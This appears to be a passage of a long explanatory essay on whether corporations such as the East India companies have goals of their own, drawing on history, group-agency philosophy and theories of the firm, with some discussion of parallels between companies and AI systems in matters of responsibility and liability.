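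In 1756 Siraj ud-Daula, the nawab (ruler) of Bengal, captured the company's settlement at Calcutta. Company officials in Madras sent Robert Clive with a small army, and he recovered the settlement. He then joined a plot among local bankers and courtiers to replace the nawab. At Plassey, in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men against an army many times larger, but much of that army stood aside because one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, was part of the plot. Mir Jafar became nawab and gave Clive about £234,000.

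More fighting followed, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the company the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and the neighbouring provinces of Bihar and Orissa. Clive expected this to bring in about £1.65 million a year after expenses. The company used much of the money to pay soldiers, most of them Indian. Its armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to between about 155,000 and 260,000 in the first years of the nineteenth century, depending on the historian. Even the lowest figure would have made it one of the largest armies in Asia.

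The rains failed in 1769, and famine struck Bengal the next year. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, thought that a third of the population had died, which is usually taken to mean about ten million people. Later estimates go as low as 1.2 million. Historians disagree about how much the company's taxes and its employees' grain trading added to the deaths. Hastings reported that tax receipts were higher in 1771 than in 1768, before the famine, because collectors had kept them up by force.

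Even so, the company ran out of money. Military costs absorbed much of the revenue, unsold tea filled its London warehouses, and its officials in Bengal had issued large bills payable in London. When a banking crisis in June 1772 made credit scarce, the company could not pay its debts or customs duties and had to ask the government for help. The directors, the shareholders and the ministers who relied on the company's payments had all wanted it to stay solvent. But its insolvency does not show that the company had a goal of its own, because it was the unplanned result of many people acting for their own reasons.

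### Orders from London and private trade

The directors in London had not ordered Clive to overthrow a government. Letters between London and Bengal took about six months each way, so the directors usually learned of a war after it had started and sometimes after it had ended. In the 1760s they repeatedly told their employees to avoid new wars and territory.

The servants had their own reasons to expand. The company paid them low salaries but let them trade for themselves. After Plassey, many of them traded inside Bengal without paying the duties that local merchants owed. A new nawab, Mir Qasim, tried to stop the abuse, and the quarrel led to war in 1763. The directors ordered their servants out of this inland trade, but Clive and other senior officials formed a private society to control the salt trade, which the directors did not manage to close until 1768.

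Most people in Britain who could have objected to the conquest soon had a share in the proceeds. Shareholders voted to raise the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766, and then to 12.5 per cent, although the directors advised restraint. From 1767 the government took £400,000 a year from the company. So the new aim of ruling Bengal came from the company's men there, and investors and ministers adopted it once it seemed profitable.

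The sociologist Emily Erikson found that little of the English company's trade followed orders from London. According to Columbia Magazine, she and Peter Bearman compiled data from the logs of 4,572 company voyages between 1601 and 1833. They found that captains left their official routes to trade for themselves, which linked Asian markets that had not been connected before. According to Ruef, Erikson estimates in her later book that formal orders account for fewer than a fifth of captains' choices of port. Nearly half of the choices followed contact in port with other crews who had recently been to the chosen port.

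Ruef points out that these figures may understate obedience. The company often told a captain only to visit a region, and Erikson counted such an order as naming the largest English trading post there. A captain who went to a smaller port nearby might have been doing what his employers wanted. Still, the directors knew they could not suppress private trade, so from the 1660s they allowed more of it, and the company gained as a result. By the 1720s its share price and volume of trade were doing much better than those of the Dutch company, which relied more on central direction and on Batavia.

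The Dutch directors faced similar distances. In the company's first years, a round trip of 476 days was exceptionally fast. Even so, not every official acted alone, and how far a governor followed the directors depended partly on the governor himself. VOC Warfare's *Communication, administration and secrecy* describes how Governor-General Maatsuiker, in the mid-seventeenth century, sent home long reports on Indian politics and left even minor matters, such as the size of a fortress, to the directors. Coen had been much more forceful. When the Dutch and English governments made peace in 1619, he complained that the directors had put the English "straight back in again" after they had all but driven themselves out of the Indies.

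Adam Smith discussed both kinds of failure in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). He wrote that directors manage other people's money, so nobody should expect them to watch over it with the "anxious vigilance" of partners with their own. Economists later made this the starting point for a formal theory of companies. Smith also thought that many people bought stock in the English company mainly for the vote, which helped them get friends appointed to posts in India. Such a shareholder could gain even if the dividend fell and the people of Bengal were ruined.

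Smith's remarks about the company's servants bear more directly on whether a company has goals of its own. He condemned their conduct but thought that most of their critics would have done no better in their place, because "they acted as their situation naturally directed". He meant that the company had put men far from home, with power over strangers and only a few years to make a fortune. On this account, the conduct could persist however often the staff changed. But the servants would still be pursuing their own advantage, so higher pay, a ban on private trade and better supervision might change how they behaved. Lord Cornwallis, governor-general from 1786, introduced all three, and private profiteering by officials fell sharply.

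### Company form, monopoly and war

If an East India company behaved badly, the cause may have been that it was a company or that it had forts, courts and troops. The historian Philip Stern favours something close to the second explanation in *The Company-State* (2011). He shows that the English company had governed people in places such as Madras, Bombay and St Helena since the seventeenth century, well before the Battle of Plassey, which is usually said to have suddenly turned its traders into rulers. It made laws, raised taxes and punished offenders in these places, and in the 1680s it fought and lost a war against the Mughal Empire. Stern therefore treats it as a kind of government in its own right.

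Gelderblom and colleagues similarly describe the Dutch company as a hybrid of a traditional partnership and a public body in which the States General had the leading position. The charter supports this description. The company fought Spain and Portugal partly because its government was at war with them, and at one point the directors asked for a subsidy, arguing that a commercial company should not have to pay for the country's wars.

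Chartered companies were not necessary for conquest, forced labour or mass death. The Portuguese Crown ran its own Asian empire from the early sixteenth century. It took Malacca by force in 1511, claimed a monopoly of the spice trade and made Asian merchants buy passes from it. Replacing a company with a state did not reliably end the harm either. From 1830 the Dutch colonial government forced villagers on Java to grow sugar, coffee and indigo for export. A famine in India under direct British rule killed more than five million people between 1876 and 1878. Comparisons between the companies and empires run by kings are rough, however, because no two colonies had the same opportunities.

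The Dutch company acted differently in different places, depending heavily on what the people it dealt with could prevent. In Japan, it obeyed a strong government. From 1641 the authorities confined its staff to Deshima, a tiny artificial island in Nagasaki harbour, and decided when its ships could come and what they could sell. The company accepted these terms for more than 150 years because the trade was valuable and it had no hope of winning a war. Under the same board and charter, it had conquered Banda, where the population was small and divided among several islands.

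The company form still made a difference, mainly through money. According to *The Emergence of the Corporate Form*, the English company kept returning its investors' capital and raising it again until 1657, 45 years after the Dutch had stopped doing so. The paper argues that the Dutch head start profoundly affected the two companies' performance. Permanent capital let the Dutch directors pay for forts and fleets that might take decades to earn anything. It also meant that investors who disliked the wars could only sell their shares to someone else, which didn't reduce the money the company had to fight them. But the form does more to explain how the conquests were sustained than why they were made. Monopoly, war powers, imperial rivalry and weak opponents seem enough to explain the decision to conquer.

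The companies are a less direct precedent for AI than they first appear, because their worst acts depended on powers that a state had given them and on thousands of soldiers, clerks and sailors who carried out the work.

### How long control took

The British Parliament first limited the English company's dividends in 1767, but it took control of the company's government of India in stages.

| Act of Parliament | Main change |
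|---|---|
| 1773 | A governor-general and council for Bengal, and a supreme court at Calcutta |
| 1784 | A government Board of Control over the company's political, military and tax affairs |
| 1813 | An end to the monopoly of trade with India, though not of the tea trade or trade with China |
| 1833 | An end to the company's trading; it continued to govern India on behalf of the Crown |
| 1858 | Direct rule by the Crown, after the Indian rebellion of 1857 |

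Parliament was first able to set conditions on the English company 16 years after Plassey, because the company needed a loan of £1.4 million. Ministers firmly controlled its policy 27 years after the battle, and the company stopped governing India after 101 years. Control was difficult partly because Parliament relied on reports that were many months old, and partly because some members owned the company's stock and the Treasury needed its money.

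State control also put British interests ahead of Indian ones. The Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the wish and honour of the nation. Yet Lord Wellesley, whom ministers chose as governor-general in 1797, went on to defeat Mysore and much of the Maratha Confederacy, the two strongest Indian powers in the south and centre. By then the objections came from the company's directors, mainly over the cost. The largest conquests therefore happened after the state had taken charge of policy, which weakens the argument that conquest resulted from a company pursuing profit beyond the state's control.

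The Dutch state had extensive powers over its company from the beginning but seldom used them to restrain it. When the charter came up for renewal in 1622, angry shareholders demanded published accounts and more say over policy. As Gelderblom and colleagues recount, the directors won a new charter by promising to let a committee of shareholders draw up the accounts, then obstructed the committee until it gave up. A war with Britain from 1780 to 1784 cut off the company's shipping and left it with debts it could not repay. A new revolutionary government replaced the directors in 1796 and took over the company's possessions and debts in 1798. The charter lapsed at the end of 1799, 178 years after the conquest of Banda.

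Investors in either company could lose money, but they could also sell their shares, while the people the companies ruled had no similar way out. On the Banda Islands, slaves went on growing nutmeg under the Dutch authorities that replaced the company. When the English company gave up trade, Parliament guaranteed its shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year and charged it to the revenues of India. Indian taxpayers were still paying it in 1874, when the company was dissolved.

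## Philosophical arguments about whether companies are agents

Historians can name people who wanted the East India companies to do most of what they did. Even so, some philosophers think a company can have intentions of its own, because its procedures combine many people's views into decisions that might not be what any of them wanted. Others think a procedure is only a way for people to act together, and that talk of what a company intends is shorthand.

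The philosopher Peter French defended the first view in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979). He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts. One is an organisational chart, which shows who reports to whom and who may decide what. The other is a set of rules for recognising a decision as the corporation's, for example because the right people voted on it and it fits established policy.

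French imagined three executives of Gulf Oil deciding whether the company should join a uranium cartel. They have many reports, forecasts and legal opinions from other departments. Each document has passed through several hands, which reduces the influence of any personal reasons its first author had for writing it in a particular way. The executives vote to join. According to French, it is correct to say both that three people voted and that Gulf Oil made a decision. Even if one executive voted yes to please a superior and another to end the meeting, the company joined for its own reasons, provided that joining the cartel carries out company policy. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, takes French to mean that a corporation is itself an agent, with agency beyond the sum of its members' agency.

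French's rules help distinguish a company's acts from those of its staff. If a driver uses the company van to rob a bank, no rule makes the robbery a company decision. But a family that votes on where to spend its holiday also has a rule, and "the family chose Wales" means little more than "most of the family wanted Wales". Real companies also may not follow their organization charts. If a founder settles a question over lunch and the board only records the result, the company's intention is the founder's. French needed a case in which the company's decision clearly differed from what its members wanted.

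### Three directors and a plant

Voting can produce such a case. Suppose three directors have to decide whether to open a plant. They agree that the company should open it if and only if it is both safe and profitable, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Is it safe? | Is it profitable? | Open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second director | Yes | No | No |
| Third director | No | Yes | No |
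| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. But if the board votes on all three questions, it will hold that the plant is safe, that it is profitable, that the company should open any plant that is both, and that the company should not open this one.

The board can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether to open the plant, in which case the plant stays closed. It can also vote on the two premises, safety and profit, and base the decision on the results, in which case the plant opens even though two of the three directors think it should not.

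The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described the problem in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) uses one of their examples, in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it. A majority answers yes to each question, but only one judge answers yes to both and so finds the defendant liable. Pettit saw that the same thing can happen in any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons, and the general problem became known as the discursive dilemma.

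How often the contradiction arises depends on how directors' opinions are distributed. Suppose each of the three directors is as likely to accept as to reject each premise, independently of the others. Then six of the 64 equally likely voting patterns, or about 9 per cent, produce the contradiction. For a very large group the figure approaches 25 per cent, because both premises can then win a bare majority while only about a quarter of the members accept both. Real directors read the same papers and listen to one another, so their opinions are rarely independent, and the figure for company boards could be much lower.

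List and Pettit also describe a more extreme case in a company owned by its workers. Three of them consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. The first worker doubts that the guard would work, the second doubts that the danger is serious, and the third cannot afford the loss. All three oppose the sacrifice, but each premise has two votes in favour. If the company voted on each premise separately and acted on the results, it would take the money out of their pay even though every member opposed it.

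This is divergence as defined earlier, and it can happen without a conspiracy or a disobedient manager. But the workers share a goal. They all want a safety measure that is needed, effective and affordable, and they disagree about whether this one is. The same arithmetic could apply to a vote on the company's aims, though neither example shows a company with an ultimate aim that its members reject. The workers would also notice the result at once and could vote again.

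List and Pettit argue that a group might decide by premises, even though the result can be very unwelcome, because groups often have to justify themselves to their members and to outsiders. A regulator may ask why a company refused to install a safety guard, and "most of us said no" is a poor reply if the minutes show that a majority accepted each reason to install it.

Earlier decisions create the same pressure. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Even if most members would rather not, the earlier votes commit the party to the cuts unless it is willing to break a promise or borrow. A company with recorded policies and long contracts is in a similar position, and the directors bound by an earlier decision may not have been on the board when it was made.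 The company's earlier aims therefore persist to some extent, although the new directors can still abandon them and accept the consequences.

### The impossibility theorem

Replacing majority voting with another rule does not solve the problem. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more people who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true. They prove that even when each person's judgements are complete and consistent, no procedure for turning those judgements into the group's own can satisfy all four conditions in the table.

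| Condition | In plain words | How a board might relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of consistent opinions that directors might hold | Appoint like-minded directors, or talk until opinions converge |
| Anonymity | Every director's opinion has equal weight | Give the chair a casting vote, or defer to the founder |
| Systematicity | The board's view of each claim depends only on what directors think of that claim, and in the same way for every claim | Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion, or leave safety to a committee |
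| Collective rationality | The board takes a view on every claim, and its views are consistent | Vote on the resolution and record no reasons |

The plant example shows why the conditions conflict. Under anonymity and systematicity, the board's view on a claim depends only on how many directors accept it, and in the same way for every claim. Two directors accept that the plant is safe, two that it is profitable, and two that it is not both, so the board must accept all three claims or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory. Rejecting them is too, because the board must take a view on every claim and would have to hold that the plant is unsafe, unprofitable, and both safe and profitable.

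A board of five has the same difficulty if two directors accept both premises, one accepts only the first, one accepts only the second and one accepts neither. On a board with an even number of directors, an equal split on a single question is enough to cause the difficulty, because the claim and its denial have equal support.

Boards routinely avoid the theorem's result, usually without knowing about the theorem. The most common way is probably to vote on a resolution but not on the reasons for it, so the board as a body has no view about those reasons. Anyone who wants to know why the plant stayed closed must then ask the individual directors, who will give different answers.

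*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) shows that the paradox also disappears if people's opinions line up along one dimension. This means that they can sit in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The three directors can't do this. The question about safety puts the third director at one end, and the question about profit puts the second at the other. The first director, the only supporter of opening the plant, is then between two opponents.

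If the third director had thought the plant neither safe nor profitable, the directors could be arranged in such a row. Majorities would then say that the plant is safe but unprofitable and should stay closed, which is what the second director believes. In general, when an odd number of people line up in this way, the group's majority views are those of the person in the middle. A board chosen for its like-mindedness may therefore be very consistent and yet hold only the views of one of its members.

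### What the theorem implies about companies

List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' attitudes and the way the group is organised, but that the group's attitude to one claim can also depend on what members think about other claims. Someone who knows only that two of three directors oppose the plant cannot tell whether the company will open it. They would also need to know what the directors think about the premises and which procedure the board uses.

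The theorem does not show that anything besides people is involved. Every yes and no in the table came from a director. People also chose the procedure and will have to unlock the gates and start the machines. List accepts that a group agent cannot act unless some of its members do.

In their later book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit made the stronger claim that facts about group agents do not readily reduce to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) calls the core of their argument invalid. A company may believe what few of its members believe, and its belief about one claim may depend on its members' beliefs about other claims, but it doesn't follow that nobody could predict the company's beliefs from facts about its members. This criticism seems right about small boards. Anyone who knew the six votes on safety and profit and the board's procedure could easily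 work out that the plant will open.

Nobody has the complete table for a firm with thousands of employees, so here List relies on a different argument, which does not use the theorem. He says that if we cannot make sense of what an organisation does without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for believing that it is one, much as physicists believe in gravity because they need it to explain how things move. He points out that economists model firms as rational actors, and that a profit-maximising firm fits this model better than any human does. The argument does not extend to pedestrians on a street, or even to workers on strike, because we can explain what they do by explaining what each person does.

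Much of the argument depends on what "indispensable" means. Assuming that an oil company wants to protect its reserves may be the quickest way to predict its lobbying, but we might be able to predict it without that assumption if we could read every manager's email and pay contract. List would answer that even then we might miss a pattern, because the company might lobby the same way under different managers with different private reasons. If so, the company's aim explains something that the managers' reasons do not. We would need data to know whether companies behave this consistently under different managers.

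As for resistance, a board that dislikes what its procedure produces can usually change the procedure, though sometimes with difficulty. Changing a British company's constitution, for instance, normally takes three quarters of the shareholders' votes, so a majority who want a change can fail to get it. Even then, the obstacle is a rule that protects the other shareholders, who could give way.

### Philosophers who deny that companies have intentions

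The philosopher John Searle distinguished mental states that something really has from those we attribute to it as a manner of speaking, which he called "as-if" intentionality. Calling a lawn thirsty may help someone predict that the grass will turn brown, but the lawn, unlike a thirsty person, does not want anything. Searle believed in collective intentions, and thought that "we intend" does not reduce to a set of "I intend" statements plus beliefs about other people. But he placed these intentions in the heads of individuals. In his view, each violinist in an orchestra intends that *we* play the symphony, and the orchestra has no mind of its own.

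The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez used this distinction against French. As Fourie recounts, Velasquez held that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that the company only carries out and shapes what they intend. In his view, people ascribe intentions to companies either by analogy with human beings or because someone, typically a legislator, has declared that companies should be treated as though they had them. In an earlier paper he had argued that an act belongs to whoever both forms the intention and moves the body that carries it out. If a board decides to dump waste and a lorry driver who had no part in the decision dumps it, Velasquez thought that either or both might be guilty, but that the company was not a third party that had formed the intention and made the movements.

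One reply is that companies differ from lawns in the ways that matter for agency. A company can correct its sales forecast, but a lawn has no representation of the weather to correct. List agrees that being able to predict something's behavior by treating it as an agent is only evidence that it is one. But he thinks companies meet his definition of agency because they also represent the world and act on their goals.

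Velasquez could answer that sales figures represent nothing until a person reads them. The disagreement is then about whether representation requires a mind, which observing companies is unlikely to settle. The answer matters a great deal for whether a company can be guilty of anything, but less for predicting what it will do. A company that behaves as if it wanted market share will keep buying rivals either way.

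In *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015), David Rönnegard argued that a moral agent must be able to form intentions and choose freely whether to act on them, and that a company can do neither apart from its members. When a board issues an order, each employee still decides whether to obey it. On this view, the company's decision resembles a request, and the actions that follow belong to the people who comply. French's supporters can reply that many employees have little practical choice, and that they follow routines in which they rarely have occasion to make one. But if enough employees refused, the order would not be carried out. Rönnegard's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a company is self-sufficient, and defenders of group agency can accept that it is not.

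Kirk Ludwig's *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) is the most thorough attempt to reduce the actions of groups to those of individuals. He began with sentences such as "we lifted the piano". This can mean that each of us contributed to one event, the lifting of the piano, though it seems to describe a group acting. Company actions are harder to explain this way because most members take no part in them. Ludwig explained them through roles. When a finance director signs a bond, the company borrows money because people have accepted rules under which that person's signature counts as the company's. He also used roles to account for changes of staff. He took "the company has sold soap since 1890" to refer to the different people who held the relevant roles at different times, which does not require a single lasting agent.

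If Ludwig's analysis succeeds, every true sentence about what a company did can be translated into sentences about people, roles and rules. But the translation may not explain what happened. The rules may be what makes successive finance directors behave alike, and knowing each director's private aims might add little. Group-agency theorists can accept Ludwig's account of how companies act and still say that the whole arrangement pursues a goal. But they would have to concede that the company adds nothing to its people and rules except a pattern in what those people do.

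Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert take positions between these two camps. For Bratman, people act together when their individual plans mesh in the right way, and this requires no group mind. Gilbert thinks that people who commit themselves jointly form a "plural subject", and that none of them can cancel the commitment alone. For example, if two people agree to walk together and one wanders off, that person owes the other an explanation. Gilbert's account fits some of the resistance a new manager meets from colleagues who consider themselves bound by an earlier understanding. It also implies that the commitment ends if all the parties agree to drop it.

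Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how humans evolved to coordinate their intentions. Tomasello's account is based on experiments, whereas the case for group agents has relied mostly on conceptual argument and worked examples.

### Agency and consciousness

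Most defenders of corporate agency deny that it implies a company such as Peugeot has feelings, though many people resist the idea because they think it does. The defenders usually rely on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does, not what it is made of. For example, the belief that it is raining is whatever state is normally caused by rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads one to take an umbrella. If that is all a belief is, then a brain, a computer or a well-organised office could have one. List describes these three kinds of "hardware" as biological, electronic and social.

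Functionalism is much more contentious as an account of consciousness, in the sense of subjective experience. In the 1970s the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China connected by radio, each doing the job of one brain cell. Together they would reproduce the workings of a mind, but Block found it hard to believe that the system as a whole would feel anything.

Materialists, who think that minds are entirely physical, generally accept that rabbits are conscious. In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that they should also accept that an intelligent alien could be conscious, even if its brain were scattered through its limbs or consisted of a colony of insects. Consciousness seems to depend on whether a system processes a lot of information in a complex way, responds flexibly to its surroundings and keeps track of its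 own condition. The United States does all of these things. Its citizens exchange enormous amounts of information, and as a country it defends its borders, negotiates with rivals and issues reports about itself. It is spread out and made up of conscious people, but Schwitzgebel thought that materialists had no good reason to count either fact as evidence against its being conscious.

Schwitzgebel's conclusion is conditional on materialism, so one can treat it as a reason to doubt materialism or to doubt our instincts about which things are conscious. Some theorists avoid the conclusion by adding a rule that a conscious being cannot have other conscious beings as parts. Schwitzgebel replied that you would not stop being conscious if a tiny part of your brain turned out to be conscious too. The argument is weaker for companies than for the United States, because even a very large firm has far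 fewer people and a narrower range of activities.

List avoids the problem by appealing to neuroscientific theories on which consciousness occurs only in systems that integrate information very tightly, with massive and rapid internal feedback, as the mammalian cortex does. Companies have nothing like this, and neither did the conventional computers of 2021. These theories are disputed, so List's conclusion is provisional. But none of the four senses of independence requires a company to be conscious, so we can ask whether a company has goals of its own without settling that dispute. A chess program can pursue a win without feeling anything, and a patient who is awake but completely paralysed can feel a great deal without being able to act.

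### Where List finds companies and AI alike

List thought philosophers had neglected the parallel between companies and AI systems, so he set it out in his 2021 paper. Both are agents other than individual human beings, and both have an internal organisation that combines information from many sources. He suggests that we can regard a company as a kind of AI that runs on people instead of electronics.

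List is mainly interested in harm for which nobody seems fully responsible. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company that ran it, but the courts held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List calls this a responsibility gap and expects AI systems to create more of them. A self-driving car might kill someone even though its designers, owner and regulators had all been reasonably careful.

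One way to close the gap is to hold the company or the AI system itself responsible. List argues that this makes sense only if the company or system can judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. A company can meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments, which let outsiders challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. He would license powerful companies and autonomous AI systems for high-stakes work only if they met these conditions. For AI, he would also accept having human or corporate representatives take full responsibility instead.

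List also finds that companies and AI systems differ in an important way, because human beings *constitute* a company but only *cause* an AI system to exist and behave as it does. A company could not act without its directors, managers and staff, whereas a finished AI system can keep working without its designers, much as adult children make decisions without their parents. The impossibility theorem therefore has no exact counterpart for AI. List and Pettit needed it because a company's attitudes depend wholly on its members' attitudes, which makes it natural to suspect that they are the same thing. There is no similar reason to identify an AI system's attitudes with those of its designers.

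A company can respond to an appeal for decency because it contains people who can. One of List's reviewers suggested that an AI system has no members who could give it this ability. List answered that engineers might produce it by some other means, but acknowledged that this would be difficult. He also thought that AI was more likely than companies to become conscious, because engineers might one day build computers that work like brains, while nobody is likely to organise a company that way.

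Later writers have mostly challenged what List proposed to do about the parallel between companies and AI. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a direct reply, argues that requiring AI to be moral asks too much of current technology when there are other ways to check a system's quality. It adds that an agreement to transfer liability can fill a responsibility gap only if there is already a good reason to hold the group taking on the liability responsible, so a company's signature would not be enough.

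Chesterman objects to the analogy itself, arguing that people can ultimately trace a company's decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to those who built it. The discursive dilemma complicates his claim about companies, because an investigator could trace the opening of the plant to three directors and still find that two of them had thought it should stay closed. But each director could at least explain their vote, and Chesterman is right that people often can't get that much explanation from a neural network.

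Fourie thinks List and others have focused too much on moral agency, which has very demanding requirements. Legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, requires much less. Fourie classes the legal agency of companies as conventional and their moral agency as contested, and regards both kinds as controversial for a single AI system. Separating the two allows lawmakers to consider whether an AI system's acts should have legal consequences without first deciding whether it understands right and wrong.

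List's contrast between constituting and causing becomes less clear when a company includes both people and software. The programme of the University of Oxford's workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) included a talk by David Storrs-Fox on whether such a mixed group could be blameworthy. If an AI system takes over a purchasing desk, people still constitute nearly all of the company. If AI systems later replace the finance department, the managers and finally the board, the remaining people will stand in the same relation to the company as designers and owners do to a machine. They may have caused it to exist and may profit from it, but it will be able to act without them.

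## Economic theories of who sets a company's goals

Economists have mostly asked whose wishes explain what a company does, leaving aside whether the company itself can have intentions. They have given four main answers: owners set the goals; managers do; nobody does, because a company is only a web of contracts; or competition does, by removing companies that lose money. All four could be partly true of the same company, but they imply different ways to change its behaviour, through new owners, new managers, new contracts or a new market respectively.

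### Owners

The best-known argument that a company's owners should set its goals is Milton Friedman's *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits* (1970). Friedman argued that an executive is the owners' employee and must run the business "in accordance with their desires". He expected most owners to want as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom, but he did not define a company by that goal. He noted that people might also set up a corporation to run a hospital or a school, and its manager would aim to provide those services.

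Owners can make a company pursue their goals because they can dismiss people who don't. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, Friedman compared this to taxing the shareholders and deciding how to spend the money. The shareholders may fire the executive. If they don't, lower profits may depress the share price until somebody buys the company and fires the executive.

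If Friedman is right, a company's aim is its owners' aim, and it changes when they change their minds or when new owners want something else. It would count against him if companies regularly acted against their owners' wishes and their executives kept their jobs. Adam Smith had already made this kind of claim when he complained about directors who managed other people's money. Friedman was also partly describing what executives ought to do, and if they can safely ignore that duty, we can't infer much from it about how companies behave.

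### Managers

Means (1931), in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry*, distinguished three things that the word "owner" tends to combine: having an interest in a business, controlling it, and managing it. If a child inherits a firm, for example, the child has the interest but a guardian has control. For practical purposes, Means treated whoever can choose the board of directors as having control. The next year, he and the lawyer Adolf Berle published a book on the separation of ownership and control, *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*.

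Investors can control a large company with relatively little money. If someone owns just over half of one company, and that company owns just over half of a second, they control the second with an interest of slightly more than a quarter. Adding a third company to the chain reduces the necessary interest to about an eighth. At the start of 1930 the Van Sweringen brothers used such a chain to control eight large American railroads, which had assets of more than $2 billion, with an investment of less than $20 million. Another method was to issue shares without votes. The investment firm Dillon Read controlled the car maker Dodge Brothers, a $130 million company, through voting shares that represented an investment of less than $2.25 million.

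In both examples, identifiable investors controlled other investors' money. Means also described companies controlled by their management. A New York Review of Books article reviewing the economist John Kenneth Galbraith's work treats this as normal in big corporations. The top officers select the board that is supposed to select them, except in times of financial trouble.

Galbraith thought that power had spread further down the company. In *The New Industrial State* (1967) he gave the name "technostructure" to everyone who contributes specialised knowledge, talent or experience to a company's group decisions. According to The New Republic's *Government and the Corporations*, he held that these people want the company to survive, so they work to reduce risk and settle for a good enough profit rather than the largest possible one. They influence customers through advertising, bring suppliers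 under the firm's control and cultivate the government departments that buy from it. Once earnings are high enough to keep shareholders and lenders from interfering, they aim for growth.

This theory supports the idea that a company's goals persist when its staff are replaced and are fairly hard for a chief executive to change. New engineers and marketing staff have the same reasons to want growth as the people they replace, because a growing firm offers more promotions. A chief executive who wanted a smaller company would depend on hundreds of specialists for the facts and plans needed to shrink it.

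Whether the theory supports the idea that a company's goals can diverge from its members' goals depends on who counts as a member. Cities Service, an energy company that Means studied, had 377,988 holders of common stock in June 1930. If shareholders count as members, an aim that only the managers shared would have lacked the support of most members. Even so, people in the company would have held that aim, as in other conflicts between principals and agents.

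Managerial theories would be hard to defend if companies with scattered shareholders behaved just like those with one dominant owner, or if it made no difference who the managers were. Researchers have tested the second possibility with company data. Another objection is that managers are less secure than Galbraith thought. Digitopoly (2017) compared the most valuable American companies of 1967 with those of fifty years later. AT&T and General Electric were still on the list, but the top firms were no longer those with the most revenue to spend on plant and staff. Adjusted for inflation and economic growth, their values were also no higher than their predecessors'. This counts against the claim that a technostructure can protect its company from the market, but it doesn't show that the specialists lacked the aims Galbraith attributed to them. The New York Review's critic did dispute whose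 aims they were, arguing that the top officers were in control.

### Nobody

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) applied the principal-agent problem to a manager who owns part of the company. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on personal comforts loses the whole dollar, but a manager who owns 10 per cent of the shares loses only 10 cents, because the other shareholders bear the rest.

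Suppose a company would be worth $10 million if its manager took no perks. The manager can choose from five perks, each costing the firm $100,000.

| Perk | Worth to the manager | Would a sole owner buy it? | Would a 10% owner buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better office | $120,000 | Yes | Yes |
| A car and driver | $70,000 | No | Yes |
| Trips on a private plane | $40,000 | No | Yes |
| A gift to the manager's old school | $15,000 | No | Yes |
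| Thicker carpets | $5,000 | No | No |

A sole owner pays the full $100,000 for each perk and buys only the office, which leaves the company worth $9.9 million. If the owner sells 90 per cent of the shares and stays on as manager, each perk costs them only $10,000, so they buy four and the company is worth $9.6 million.

The manager bears the whole $300,000 loss if the new shareholders can foresee the manager's behaviour. They will then pay only 90 per cent of $9.6 million, or $8.64 million, which leaves the manager with $9.6 million once the remaining shares, worth $960,000, are included. The three extra perks are worth $125,000 to the manager, who is still $175,000 worse off than as sole owner. It would therefore make sense for the manager to pay up to $175,000 for an auditor who could credibly prevent the extra spending.

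Jensen and Meckling called the $300,000 a "residual loss". They defined the total cost of an agency relationship as this loss plus what the principal spends on monitoring and what the agent spends on guarantees. Their model assumes that outside shareholders have no vote and predict the manager's behavior correctly on average. They suspected that lost effort was a bigger problem than perks, since a manager with few shares has less reason to take on the trouble of a promising new venture.

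In the example, the manager wanted comforts and cash, the investors wanted shares at a fair price, and nobody aimed at a company worth $9.6 million. Jensen and Meckling concluded from cases like this that a company is a legal fiction that serves as a "nexus", or meeting point, for contracts among individuals, and that it behaves like a market. We don't usually say that the wheat market wanted a higher price, and they thought it equally misleading to ask what a firm's objective should be. Friedman also held that only people have responsibilities, but he believed that the owners should give the company its purpose.

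On this view, a company can produce results that none of its members want, but those results are not goals. The results may outlast a manager, because a successor with similar tastes and 10 per cent of the shares will bring back the car and the plane trips. The way to stop this is to change the contract, for example by giving the manager more shares or the investors a right to inspect the accounts.

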